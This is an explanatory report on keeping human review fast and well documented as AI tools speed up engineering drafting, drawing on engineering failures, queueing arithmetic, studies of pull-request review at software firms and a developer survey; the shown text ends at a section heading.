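# Keeping human review fast and defensible in AI-assisted engineering

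## How engineering work is checked, and why faster drafting moves the delay

In most branches of engineering, before work reaches users or a building site, a second person examines it, tests or calculations support it, and someone identified by name and position accepts responsibility for it. These practices developed when producing the work took much longer than checking it. AI tools have changed that proportion because they can write a program change in minutes, and they increasingly draft drawings, calculations and checks against building codes. An *AI first pass* is work or checking that an AI system does before a person examines it.

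Reviewers have not sped up to match faster drafting. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) starts from the observation that AI can write code faster than humans can review it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses human bottlenecks to explain the gap between how much code AI helps people write and how much software they release. The practical problem is to arrange the work so that an engineer can check an AI draft quickly and still show, years later, what the check involved.

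### A software change

In *review*, a competent person other than the author examines a piece of work before it goes any further. Software has the lightest form of review.

Suppose a developer at a payroll company changes the rule that rounds overtime. The developer edits a copy of the code and opens a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that is reviewed before it joins the main code. Automated tests first run the program on known inputs, such as seven minutes of overtime, and compare each result with an answer worked out beforehand. If the tests pass, the change goes to *code review*, where a colleague reads the changed lines, may comment on them, and then approves the change, rejects it or asks for another version.

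Tests and reviewers find different faults. Tests cover only the cases someone thought of. A reviewer may notice a missing case, such as a shift that crosses midnight, or may see that the developer misread the labour agreement. Tests based on the same misreading will pass even though the code is wrong.

Code review used to involve much more procedure. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, date the formal version to 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM introduced an inspection with assigned roles, private preparation and a face-to-face meeting. Work could not proceed until someone had verified every correction against a checklist. Fagan reported that inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing began. A later study by Votta found that inspectors caught most defects while preparing alone, so the meeting mattered less than Fagan had supposed.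 Open-source projects, whose members could not meet, reviewed one another's changes by email, and the pull request became standard after GitHub launched in 2008. Kamalı and colleagues describe the move away from formal inspection as trading rigour for speed. Teams recovered some of the rigour by requiring builds and tests to pass before anyone reviews a change. The pull request was therefore already a quick form of review when AI drafting arrived, with little procedure left to cut.

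### A building drawing

Structural engineers check more slowly and keep more written records. Under the Alaska transportation department's *Alaska Bridges and Structures Manual* (2023), a checker prepares calculations independently of the designer's, then marks every item on every sheet "OK" or "No Good". The designer and checker meet to resolve discrepancies, the designer revises the plans, and a senior engineer reviews the result for quality. The engineer of record, who is responsible for the structural design, signs only after that review.

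That signature is a *sign-off*, a recorded statement that work is fit to proceed, made by a named person who answers for it. In Washington State, WSDOT's *Contract plan stamping policy* (2021) describes stamping and signing as the final steps of checking, which signify a review by those in responsible charge. Responsible charge is the legal standard of control and knowledge that a licensed engineer must have over work before sealing it. The Missouri Revised Statutes' *Personal seal, how used, effect of* (2005) makes licensees personally responsible for the contents of every document they seal. A colleague's click on "approve" serves a similar purpose for the payroll change, though the law regulates it much less.

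All of this can be present and still fail, as a drawing for the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City shows. In July 1981 two suspended walkways in the hotel fell into a crowded lobby and killed 114 people. The Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988) examines structural drawing S405.1, which covered the connections between the steel hanger rods and the beams under the walkways. If one of these connections failed, no other would have taken up the load. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, testified that he meant the steel fabricator to design the connections. The fabricator thought the drawing showed connections that the engineer had already designed. Some load figures in Duncan's preliminary sketches never reached the final drawings.

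The fabricator then proposed a change to the rods that effectively doubled the load on the connection, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*. Duncan approved it without confirming that it was acceptable, and he never reviewed the fabricator's detailed shop drawings. His superior, Jack Gillum, had put his seal on the structural drawings. A state commission found Gillum grossly negligent because he had neither reviewed S405.1 himself nor made sure that someone else had. Both men lost their licences, and the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the decision.

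The walkway drawing had a seal and the payroll change had an approval, but nobody could produce a calculation showing that the walkway connection would carry its load. The remedy for that kind of gap is *traceability*, which means recording links from each requirement to the work that meets it and the check that confirmed it. For the walkway, the links would run from the design load to the connection detail, then to a calculation, and then to a checker's dated initials. For the payroll change, they would run from a clause in the labour agreement to specific lines of code, then to a test and a reviewer's comment.

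### What "fast" and "defensible" mean

A review is *fast* if little time passes between the author's request and the reviewer's decision. That time consists of waiting and examining, which need different remedies. *Speed of Code Reviews*, Google's guide for its reviewers, is mostly about waiting. It sets one business day as the maximum time for a response and treats quick individual responses as more important than finishing the whole review quickly. To shorten the examining, it advises reviewers to ask authors to split unmanageably large changes into smaller ones. It also tells reviewers to spend enough time to be certain that their approval means the code meets the company's standards.

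A *defensible review* is one whose record lets an outsider establish what was checked, by whom, against what and on what evidence. The outsider may be an investigator, a court or the engineer who inherits the structure, and often arrives long after the review. When the I-35W highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, killing 13 people, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had to examine a design from the 1960s. *Design Error*, a set of slides from the board's meeting, lists some 3,000 documents among the material reviewed, including checked and unchecked computation sheets. The fault was that the gusset plates, the steel plates that tie the beams together at the joints, were too thin. Investigators looked for the design calculations and found none, according to MPR News' *NTSB investigators surprised by what they found* (2008), and the design firm had gone out of business.

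As part of the federal response, the Federal Highway Administration's *Guidance on QC/QA in Bridge Design* (2011) recommends that every plan sheet carry the dated names or initials of its designer and checker. It also recommends keeping the design calculations, check calculations, and review comments with their resolutions in the permanent file. Anyone reading such a file can see whether a calculation is missing before the bridge opens.

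Review can gain speed at the expense of defensibility, or the reverse. A *silent approval*, a human approval with no written comment, takes seconds, but nobody can later tell whether the reviewer read the change carefully. If a manager instead required a written justification for every changed line, the record would be detailed, but the queue would be long and reviewers would spend on paperwork the hours they needed for reading.

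Some methods avoid most of the conflict because checking itself produces the marks. At Wisconsin's transportation department, WisDOT, reviewers and designers mark up a set of plans until every item is highlighted or marked in red and ticked in blue and green, with three sets of dated initials. The department adds that its procedures "do not guarantee against plan errors". That caution applies to defensible review generally, because a good record shows that people took care, but they may still have been wrong.

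### The arithmetic of a review queue

Why should faster drafting lengthen the wait at all? The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer who takes jobs in order of arrival. Jobs arrive at random, and the time that each one needs also varies at random around an average. If the reviewer can handle more jobs a day than arrive, then

mean time in the system = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals),

where both rates are per day and the time in the system includes the examination itself. With capacity for 10 reviews a day, the average examination takes a tenth of a day. The rest is waiting.

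| Arrivals per day | Mean time in the system | Of which waiting | Mean number of jobs in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 0.1 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 0.4 days | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 1.9 days | 19 |
| 12 | no stable value | grows without limit | grows by 2 a day |

Going from 8 arrivals a day to 9.5 adds 19% to the work and quadruples the delay. The reviewer works at the same speed but has less idle time to catch up after a busy morning. At 12 arrivals a day, the reviewer falls behind by 2 a day and after 20 working days has 40 reviews waiting, which would take four days to clear even if nothing new came in.

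Because of the same steepness, a modest reduction in examining time can remove most of the waiting. At 9.5 arrivals a day, raising capacity from 10 reviews a day to 12 cuts the mean time from two days to 0.4.

This model of a review office is simplified. Real teams have several reviewers, and sometimes only one of them can judge a certain kind of change. Urgent jobs go first. An AI agent may submit a batch of changes within a minute, and batches make waits longer than the formula gives. Reviewers also send work back. If they return one in five pull requests at every round, 8 new ones a day turn into 10 reviews a day (8 ÷ 0.8). That is the entire capacity, so the wait no longer settles at half a day but keeps growing. Returned work matters more with AI drafting because, in the research that Kamalı and colleagues survey, AI-generated contributions go through more review rounds than human-written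 ones.

The model's most serious omission is that it treats capacity as fixed, when in fact people who see a long queue read faster. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that as the queue grows, time pressure turns review into a formality. It concludes, more radically, that independent AI agents should do the reviewing and humans should step in only when an agent flags uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold. One can accept the observation without accepting that conclusion. If a team's review times hold steady while its output doubles, it may have found a better method or its reviewers may have stopped reading, and one cannot tell which from the delay figures alone.

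Even without a queue, speeding up one stage of a job has a limited effect on the total time. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which concerns hardware design, gives an illustrative case where drafting takes 20% of the total time and a tool makes it 20 times faster. The whole job gets only 1.235 times faster, and an infinitely fast tool would bring that to 1.25. If the draft was already ready before a fixed review slot, finishing it earlier does not make the job finish sooner. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) makes a similar point using Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints, a management theory which holds that improving a step other than the bottleneck does not change the output of the whole system.

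Both arguments are optimistic because they depend on review time staying constant. Faster drafting usually means more drafts. If it raises a team's output from 8 pull requests a day to 9.5, each change spends an extra day and a half in review, so a developer who saved half a day on the writing gets the change into use a day later than before.

### When an AI draft saves time

A draft can also fail to save time before any queue forms, because somebody has to check it and some drafts need repair. It saves time only if

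checking time + (chance of repair × repair time) < time to do the work by hand.

Take a calculation that needs 4 hours by hand. Repairing a bad AI draft takes 3 hours, and 40% of drafts need repair, so the expected repair is 1.2 hours. With one hour of checking, the total is 2.2 hours. With three hours of checking it is 4.2, and the engineer would have done better to start from a blank sheet. The break-even point is 2.8 hours of checking. (Time spent writing the request and waiting for the draft belongs on the left-hand side too, where it is not negligible.)

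Varying these numbers shows that making a draft easy to check can save more time than making it perfect. A draft that never needs repair saves one hour if checking takes three hours, while a draft that is bad two times in five saves an average of 1.8 hours if checking takes one.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, applied nearly the same condition to measured times. The tasks took experts an average of 404 minutes by hand, and reviewing a deliverable took 109. The paper assumed that the expert would redo the whole task whenever the model's version was not better than a human professional's. Under that assumption, working with GPT-5, which won 39% of its comparisons, was 1.12 times faster than working by hand, while working with the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5%, was slower. The assumption is harsh, since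 many losing drafts were usable, and today's models are much stronger than those of 2025. But Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that if an expert still reviews every output for 109 minutes, even a flawless model that answers instantly makes this work only about 3.7 times faster.

### The cost of what the check misses

So far the sums assume that checking finds every error. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their own sums leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. The left-hand side of the condition therefore needs another term, the extra chance of a missed error multiplied by what that error costs later. Only the chance above the rate for hand work counts, because engineers working by hand also make mistakes that nobody catches.

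In the four-hour example, one hour of checking saved 1.8 hours. If the AI route lets through three more errors in every hundred jobs, it still saves time overall as long as each missed error causes a loss of less than 60 hours on average (1.8 ÷ 0.03). Sixty hours might cover a wrong rounding rule that an employee reports the following week, but the harm from a walkway failure would far exceed it.

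Lijo calls this threshold the break-even defect cost and computes it for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task that looked ordinary but that the AI model handled badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those who had GPT-4 and some instruction in using it were right 60% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. The tool saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes of work, and Lijo doubts that many clients would agree to those terms.

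The easiest way to make an AI tool look fast is to skip the checking. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, doesn't check it and finishes in six. The second analyst looks better if only time is measured, but has passed on the two wrong figures and left somebody else to find them.

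How much checking is enough depends on the stakes. Lijo models checking as a search in which each further minute has the same chance of finding an error that is there. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten and missing it loses 600, then checking is worthwhile when more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. Above that rate, a reviewer who knows how often drafts are wrong will check for longer when errors are more common, and about 0.85% of drafts will still be defective after review, whatever the initial rate. A more accurate AI tool then makes the work faster without reducing the errors that get through, while making checking faster does both. The exact result depends on the assumed shape of the search, and it changed when Lijo tried other shapes. In this example, showing that a tool errs rarely enough to go unchecked takes 352 audited drafts in a row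 without an error.

All of this assumes the reviewer knows how far to trust the draft. In the same model, a reviewer who thinks the tool is ten times more reliable than it is can save about 12 minutes of working time per draft but lose more than 33 minutes once the missed errors are counted.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it missed, because the machine has already checked. The idea comes from human-factors research in aviation, which studies how people work with equipment such as cockpit automation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias can lead to an omission error, in which a person fails to notice a problem because the machine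 did not detect it, as when a bridge checker passes over a missing gusset-plate calculation that the software had not flagged. It can also lead to a commission error, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when the checker accepts the software's statement that an undersized plate complies. Expertise gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment in which very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI system suggested the right category, but only 45.5% when it suggested the wrong one.

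## A company that doubled its code output, and what happened to review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged. Merging a pull request adds an approved change to the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company and the 196,212 pull requests they opened between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the order.

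The company was unusually well placed to succeed. It did not cap spending on AI tools, and many of its code repositories were new. New repositories saw the largest gains. The company's records cover both writing and reviewing code, so they also show what reviewers did as their load doubled.

### How the study isolates the effect of AI

A comparison of April 2026 with early 2025 can't show how much of the doubling came from AI, because the order itself put pressure on everyone and much else changed in the meantime. He and colleagues therefore used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. The design is "staggered" because developers joined the first group at different dates, each in the month when usage logs first recorded them using Cursor or Claude Code, two AI coding tools.

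Suppose Ana opens 20 pull requests in August, starts using AI in September and opens 26 in October. Over the same months, colleagues who have not started using AI go from 20 to 22. Something other than AI, perhaps the order or a deadline, raised their output by 10% and presumably did the same for Ana. She would then have opened 22 without AI, so only the increase from 22 to 26, about 18%, counts as the effect of adopting it. The study makes this kind of comparison for 451 developers who adopted AI, using a comparison group that includes 113 who never did.

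The method works only if adopters would have followed the same path as their colleagues without AI. They did in the months before adoption, which is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that someone resolved to work harder in the same month they started using AI. By early 2026, late in the period, almost everyone had adopted AI, which left few non-users for comparison. Estimates of the average effect range from 14% to 42%, depending on the comparison group, and the two strictest (14% and 18%) are not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

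The main estimate is that a developer's output rose about 12% when they started using AI and grew with use to about 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, for users and non-users alike. Better models or AI reviewers, or something unrelated to AI, may have caused it, and the data can't show which. AI's contribution is therefore between 1.5-fold and the full 2.09-fold.

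The company's review figures have no comparison group, because review changed for every developer at once. The shares of pull requests that people reviewed are before-and-after figures from one company. They are sound as a description of what changed, but the claim that faster drafting caused the change rests on the timing and the lack of an obvious alternative explanation.

### Where the extra pull requests went

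The company's total volume of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. Output per developer rose 2.09-fold, and the number of developers writing pull requests grew about 1.5-fold (3.1 ÷ 2.09). The number of reviewers also rose 1.5-fold, so developers were not dropping out of reviewing, but each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to review. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

Over the same period, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. *Substantive reviews*, human reviews with at least one written comment, fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed near half.

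These percentages are easy to misread because the total was growing so fast. The table applies them to an imaginary company that starts with 1,000 pull requests a month and grows at the same rate.

| Human review received | Before the order | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 390 | 650 | 1.7-fold |
| Silent approval only | 500 | 1,460 | 2.9-fold |
| None | 110 | 990 | 9-fold |
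| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 | 3.1-fold |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before. The number of changes they commented on also grew, but only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. He and colleagues found the same pattern for individuals. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled.

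AI-authored pull requests also moved more slowly through review. The study compared them with other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones waited about 15% longer for their first human review and took about 20% longer from that review to the merge. Developers opened them only about 3% sooner after the first saved change.

Reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on AI-authored changes but did not put them through more rounds of revision, so rework does not seem to explain the delay. Developers may have used AI for changes that were harder in ways that line counts don't measure, which would explain some of the difference. Late in the period, the company began letting AI review and automatic approval clear some changes without a person, which had the opposite effect by shortening the wait for many of them.

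Across the company, the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and fell in early 2026. For changes that received a substantive review, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak near 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The company-wide figure improved because fewer changes went through substantive review, so a manager watching only that figure would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

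### Silent approval as a warning sign

A single approval without comment doesn't prove that the review was careless, because the reviewer may have read every line of a clean change or settled any questions with its author in conversation. Half of this company's pull requests were already approved without comment before the order, so the practice did not begin with AI drafting.

The trend is more worrying, because each person's commented reviews stayed at three a month while their review load doubled. If reviewers were reading as carefully as before and found something worth writing about equally often, that number should have doubled too. It is as though each reviewer had a fixed amount of attention and clicked through the remaining reviews.

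Reviewers running out of attention would explain the fall in human comments better than AI review would, though nobody measured how long reviewers spent reading. AI reviewers were examining five in six changes by then, and they may have raised the small points first, leaving people less to write. That could explain part of the fall. But AI-authored changes drew more human comments than comparable changes did, so their growth to about 90% of the total should by itself have increased commenting.

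Whatever the cause, the written record of human review is thinner: the share of changes with no written human comment rose from about 61% before the order to about 79% by April 2026. The AI reviewer's comments survive and may help an investigator reconstruct what the software flagged, but they don't show that the person who approved the change considered them.

The count is easy to track because review platforms already store approvals and comments. It is most useful when tracked over time for one reviewer or team and compared with the number of requests they receive, because habits differ too much for a single acceptable level. It would stop working if a manager made it a quota, since reviewers could meet it by typing "looks good".

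### Merged pull requests as a target

The company's developers really were producing more code. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and the obvious way to game this company's target was to split work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues looked for splitting, but found that pull requests of ten lines or fewer fell from 31% of the total to 22%. New features and bug fixes also grew faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

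The target had a different weakness on the reviewing side. The count of merged changes rises when reviewers get better at their work, but also when they stop reading the changes. An engineer who spends an hour reviewing a colleague's change adds nothing to their own total. If they approve it without comment in a minute, they have 59 minutes left for work that does count. The study doesn't show that engineers reasoned this way, but the target did nothing to discourage it.

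The count also left out cost. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, not counting reviewers' time. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues call that essentially flat, and the rate did change little, but because volume tripled, about five times as many pull requests never merged. Some of those had presumably taken up a reviewer's time first.

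The number of merged changes also doesn't measure the code's value. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they could not establish whether the additional bug fixes repaired old faults or new ones introduced by AI drafts. The paper recommends setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review, and tracking the code that people no longer examine.

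### Did the missing review matter?

A *revert* is a pull request that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. Reverts declined slightly as a share of all changes across the company, and their share did not rise among developers after they adopted AI. It should have risen if thinner review had let through much more broken code.

He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within seven days of an AI-authored change, its author was about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also about five points more likely to open a new feature there. People who had just merged AI-written work were busier in general, with no sign that bug fixes increased more than new features.

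One reading is that much of the human review was unnecessary. People were already approving half of all changes without comment, and if those reviews had rarely prevented problems, the company lost little when some of them disappeared. AI reviewers, which covered most changes, also provided a substitute. On this view, reviewers had been spending hours on changes that did not need them, and the load forced the company to find out which ones.

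The other interpretation is that counts of reverts and quick fixes miss slow damage. Developers revert changes that fail soon and visibly, but not ones that duplicate an existing function, add a security hole nobody has exploited yet, or make the next change harder. An overtime rule that mishandles midnight shifts might run for a year before an employee complains, and by then a developer would write a new fix instead of reverting the old change. Reverts may even fall when reviewers read less of the code, since somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it.

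Growth also makes the revert rate look lower when reverts lag behind merges. If developers merge 1,000 changes in January and revert 20 of them in April, when they merge 1,500, April's revert rate is 1.3%, even though 2% of January's changes were bad. Volume tripled at this company, so a constant failure rate could look like an improvement.

The evidence rules out a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. It can't show much about the following two years, because the least-reviewed code was only months old when the data ended in April 2026 and slow damage takes time to appear.

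Better records would help decide between the two interpretations. For at least a year or two after merging each change, the company would need to link outages and customer complaints to the change that caused them, and later fixes to the lines they repaired. It could then compare changes by the human review they had received. The comparison would still be unfair because people choose to read risky changes closely, so closely read changes might fail more often.

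An audit of randomly chosen changes avoids that bias. The company would sample changes that are about to merge with a silent approval or no human review, and give them to an engineer with enough time to read them properly. If 300 such audits turned up no serious faults, the company could be 95% confident that a careful reader would find one in fewer than about 1% of these changes. That would be good evidence that the missing review wasn't needed to find faults. If the auditors kept finding serious problems while the revert rate stayed flat, the revert rate would be the wrong thing to watch. Neither result would show whether anyone still understood the code well enough to change it safely. To assess that, the company could track how long engineers take to modify parts of the program that nobody reviewed.

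### Other firms reviewed harder

He and colleagues regard their company as close to a best case for output, and its target for merged changes may have made it unusual in review too. For the broadest check, Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from customers of the software analytics firm Jellyfish to compare firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late or not at all. The design is again staggered difference-in-differences, but it compares whole firms instead of individual developers. It relies on the fact that security checks, legal approval and trials delay adoption by different amounts at different firms, for reasons that have little to do with how fast those firms are growing.

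The paper's August 2026 version covers 718 firms up to March 2026. After firms adopted AI agents (tools that carry out longer coding tasks with little supervision), lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Finished work, measured by tasks marked as resolved in the firms' tracking software, did not rise significantly, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%.

A revision of 14 November changed the sample to 655 firms and extended it to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that in the revised results pull requests rose 35.7% and resolved tasks rose 13.7%, an increase the economists call borderline. The new estimate for resolved tasks is above the ceiling in the August version. Five more months of stronger tools might explain the difference, or the different set of firms. Either way, the popular summary of the August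 version, that agents produce more code but no more software, now looks too strong.

The revision found that pull requests took 56% longer to go from submission to approval. Changes waited about 60% longer for someone to pick them up, and the review itself took nearly 60% longer. Comments per change rose by 39%. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 23% while labour spent on review rose by 43%. About 79% of the firms had AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

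People at the Jellyfish firms seem to have reviewed more code, and more closely. At the company with the target, by contrast, the number of written reviews per person stayed level, and the extra code went through without comments or without human review. Woodruff had argued earlier that week that most overloaded teams turn review into a rubber stamp, but withdrew the claim after reading the revision, cautioning that firms paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

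The contrast may be less sharp than it looks, because the average number of comments can rise while more changes are approved without any. Suppose four changes in ten receive five comments each and the rest receive none, for an average of two. If three in ten later receive ten comments each, the average rises to three, even though seven in ten now receive none. Something similar may have happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. Average comments per change rose there after the order (though that count may include AI reviewers' remarks), while the share of changes with a written human comment fell by almost half. The share of changes approved without comment at the Jellyfish firms would show whether their averages also hid unread changes.

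The two studies agree on defects, which is hard to explain because human review changed differently in each. The revision found no significant change in bug reports per developer at firms where people reviewed more. He and colleagues found no rise in reverts at a company where people reviewed a smaller share of changes. Perhaps the additional review at the Jellyfish firms did little to reduce defects. It may instead have stopped many worse drafts from getting through, as Woodruff believes. Or bug reports and reverts may both be too coarse to show the difference.

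The studies' findings on rework also conflict. Chen and Stratton found that a larger share of changes needed revision after firms adopted agents, which is consistent with the research on AI-generated contributions that Kamalı and colleagues surveyed. At the single company, however, AI-authored changes went through no more review rounds than other changes. A firm can check whether its own rework has increased by counting review rounds.

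Hiring would not quickly relieve the shortage of reviewers. In the revised data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. A new engineer can write code with an AI tool in the first week, but takes much longer to learn details such as why the payroll module rounds as it does.

Surveys suggest the complaint is common, though they can't establish its size. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a poll of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 14% worked somewhere with clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. A company that sells AI code review tools sponsored the poll. Buying such a tool may not be enough, since Murphy-Hill found that people who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up.

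### From code written to software released

The Jellyfish data cover work inside firms, while Demirer and colleagues tracked the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to published releases. They had a harder time finding a comparison group, because developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. So they matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

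| What they counted | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Review can't account for all of the shrinkage that Demirer and colleagues attribute to human bottlenecks. The steepest drop, from 17.3 to 3.9, is between lines of code and files changed. It occurs before a colleague sees anything, and wordier code may explain much of it. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, since a project that publishes monthly may put more into each release without publishing more often. Review could matter most between pull requests and releases, where the figure falls from 2.5 to 1.3, though testing and decisions about what to ship could also contribute to that drop.

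Demirer and colleagues estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and the lower it is, the more the human stages hold back the rest. At 0.25, if AI drafts become 10% cheaper relative to human effort, a firm that minimises its costs raises the ratio of drafts to effort by only about 2.5%. At zero, the ratio would be fixed. Above one, plenty of drafts could largely make up for a shortage of reviewers.

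The standard formula with this property shows what it means for a team. If drafts (D) and human effort (H) have equal weight, which is an assumption for the sake of the example, then

output = (½ × D⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where the exponent of −3 comes from 1 − 1 ÷ 0.25. Setting everything to 1 at the start gives these results:

| Drafts | Human effort | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.25 |
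| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

Doubling the drafts raises output by 21%, and doubling them again adds almost nothing. A team that has already doubled its drafts would gain far more from 20% more capacity for review and the other human work, which would raise output from 1.21 to 1.42 times the original level. Losses also accumulate across stages, because each stage works on the output of the one before. After a second human stage of the same kind, the original doubling raises output by only 9%.

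The value of 0.25 comes from fitting this kind of model to the shrinkage in the data, so it summarises the shortfall and is not separate proof that human work caused it. The value could also change with the tools in use. A tool that made changes easier to check would increase what an hour of human effort achieves, and one that took over part of the checking would reduce the need for that effort.

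The commercial pressure to do either is strong. Woodruff reports a five-year simulation from the November revision in which software output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace, but rises by 341% if review speeds up as fast as coding.

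## What 2,590 developers said makes review manageable

In that simulation, the outcome depends on whether review speeds up. Murphy-Hill and his colleagues Kaia Newman, Christian Bird and Jenna Butler asked reviewers what would help. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and then, in July and August 2026, surveyed 2,590 others there. Their paper does not name the company, but three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and Newman did the research as an intern there.

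Most of the interviewees were among the heaviest reviewers in two large code repositories. The survey went to a random sample of people who had recently commented on code, and about 9% replied. Each person saw only some of the questions, and only those who had worked professionally before AI drafting compared the periods before and after it, so most of the before-and-after figures are based on about 300 answers. That is enough to establish a large difference among respondents, though people with strong feelings about review may have been more likely to reply.

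### How AI drafts add to a reviewer's work

The first column of figures below gives the share of developers who met a problem in at least half of their recent reviews. The other two give the shares who meet it more often and less often than before authors used AI.

| Problem | At least half the time | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
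| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer spent extra time on a poorly explained change | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code looked right but was subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

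The most common complaint was that changes were too large. Interviewees said they had to understand the surrounding context before they could judge a change, which takes longer when the change touches more files.

Authors who can't explain their code also take up reviewers' time. A reviewer who asks why a new overtime rule ignores shifts that cross midnight would once have had an answer in a minute. An author who never read the code can only pass the question to the AI agent, and the reviewer then has to judge the agent's answer as well. One interviewee described coaching an agent through the code's author in this way, and the agent still got the change wrong.

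Descriptions of code changes have improved. Far more respondents said missing context had become rarer than said it had become more common, perhaps because AI tools write descriptions that authors used to skip. A clear description no longer suggests that the author understood the change.

The evidence on unclear intent is more mixed. Interviewees complained of AI-written additions that nobody had asked for. One said he often asks authors whether they meant to include something, and often they did not. In the survey, 56% said they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed. But 31% said they lacked the author's reasoning more often than before, while 33% said they lacked it less often.

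The heaviest reviewers may have a worse experience than these averages suggest. Interviewees reported more repeated mistakes and more authors who ignored their comments, while survey respondents on the whole reported fewer of both. If a few people do much of a company's reviewing, their experience affects the review queue more than the average reviewer's does.

### AI review did not make it easier to keep up

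Of the 322 people who answered the question, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this, because AI tools now catch many small errors before a person looks. Others had no choice, since they could no longer read every line.

Keeping up with the volume of review was difficult for 62% of reviewers and not difficult for 18%. Of the 825 who compared review before and after authors began using AI, 56% said keeping up had become harder. Using four measures of AI use and exposure, the researchers found no sign that people who used AI to review, or saw more of its comments, had less difficulty. People who had personally used AI to review reported slightly more.

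Yet 68% of respondents said AI had made their reviewing faster, and only 11% said it had made it slower. Both answers can be true, because a change can take longer to get through review even when the reviewing itself is faster. Suppose a reviewer can handle 10 changes a day and receives 8, and each change spends half a day on average waiting and being reviewed. An AI tool raises the reviewer's capacity to 12 a day, but colleagues with AI tools now send 11.5. Each change then takes two days on average.

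Difficulty with reviews may also lead people to adopt AI review, rather than result from it. One architect built a review agent because he could have spent eight hours a day on reviews alone. If the most overloaded people adopt AI review first, they'll report more difficulty even if the tool helps them. The survey gives a team no reason to expect that buying AI review will clear its backlog, though it can't show that AI review is useless.

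### The practices that respondents rated most helpful

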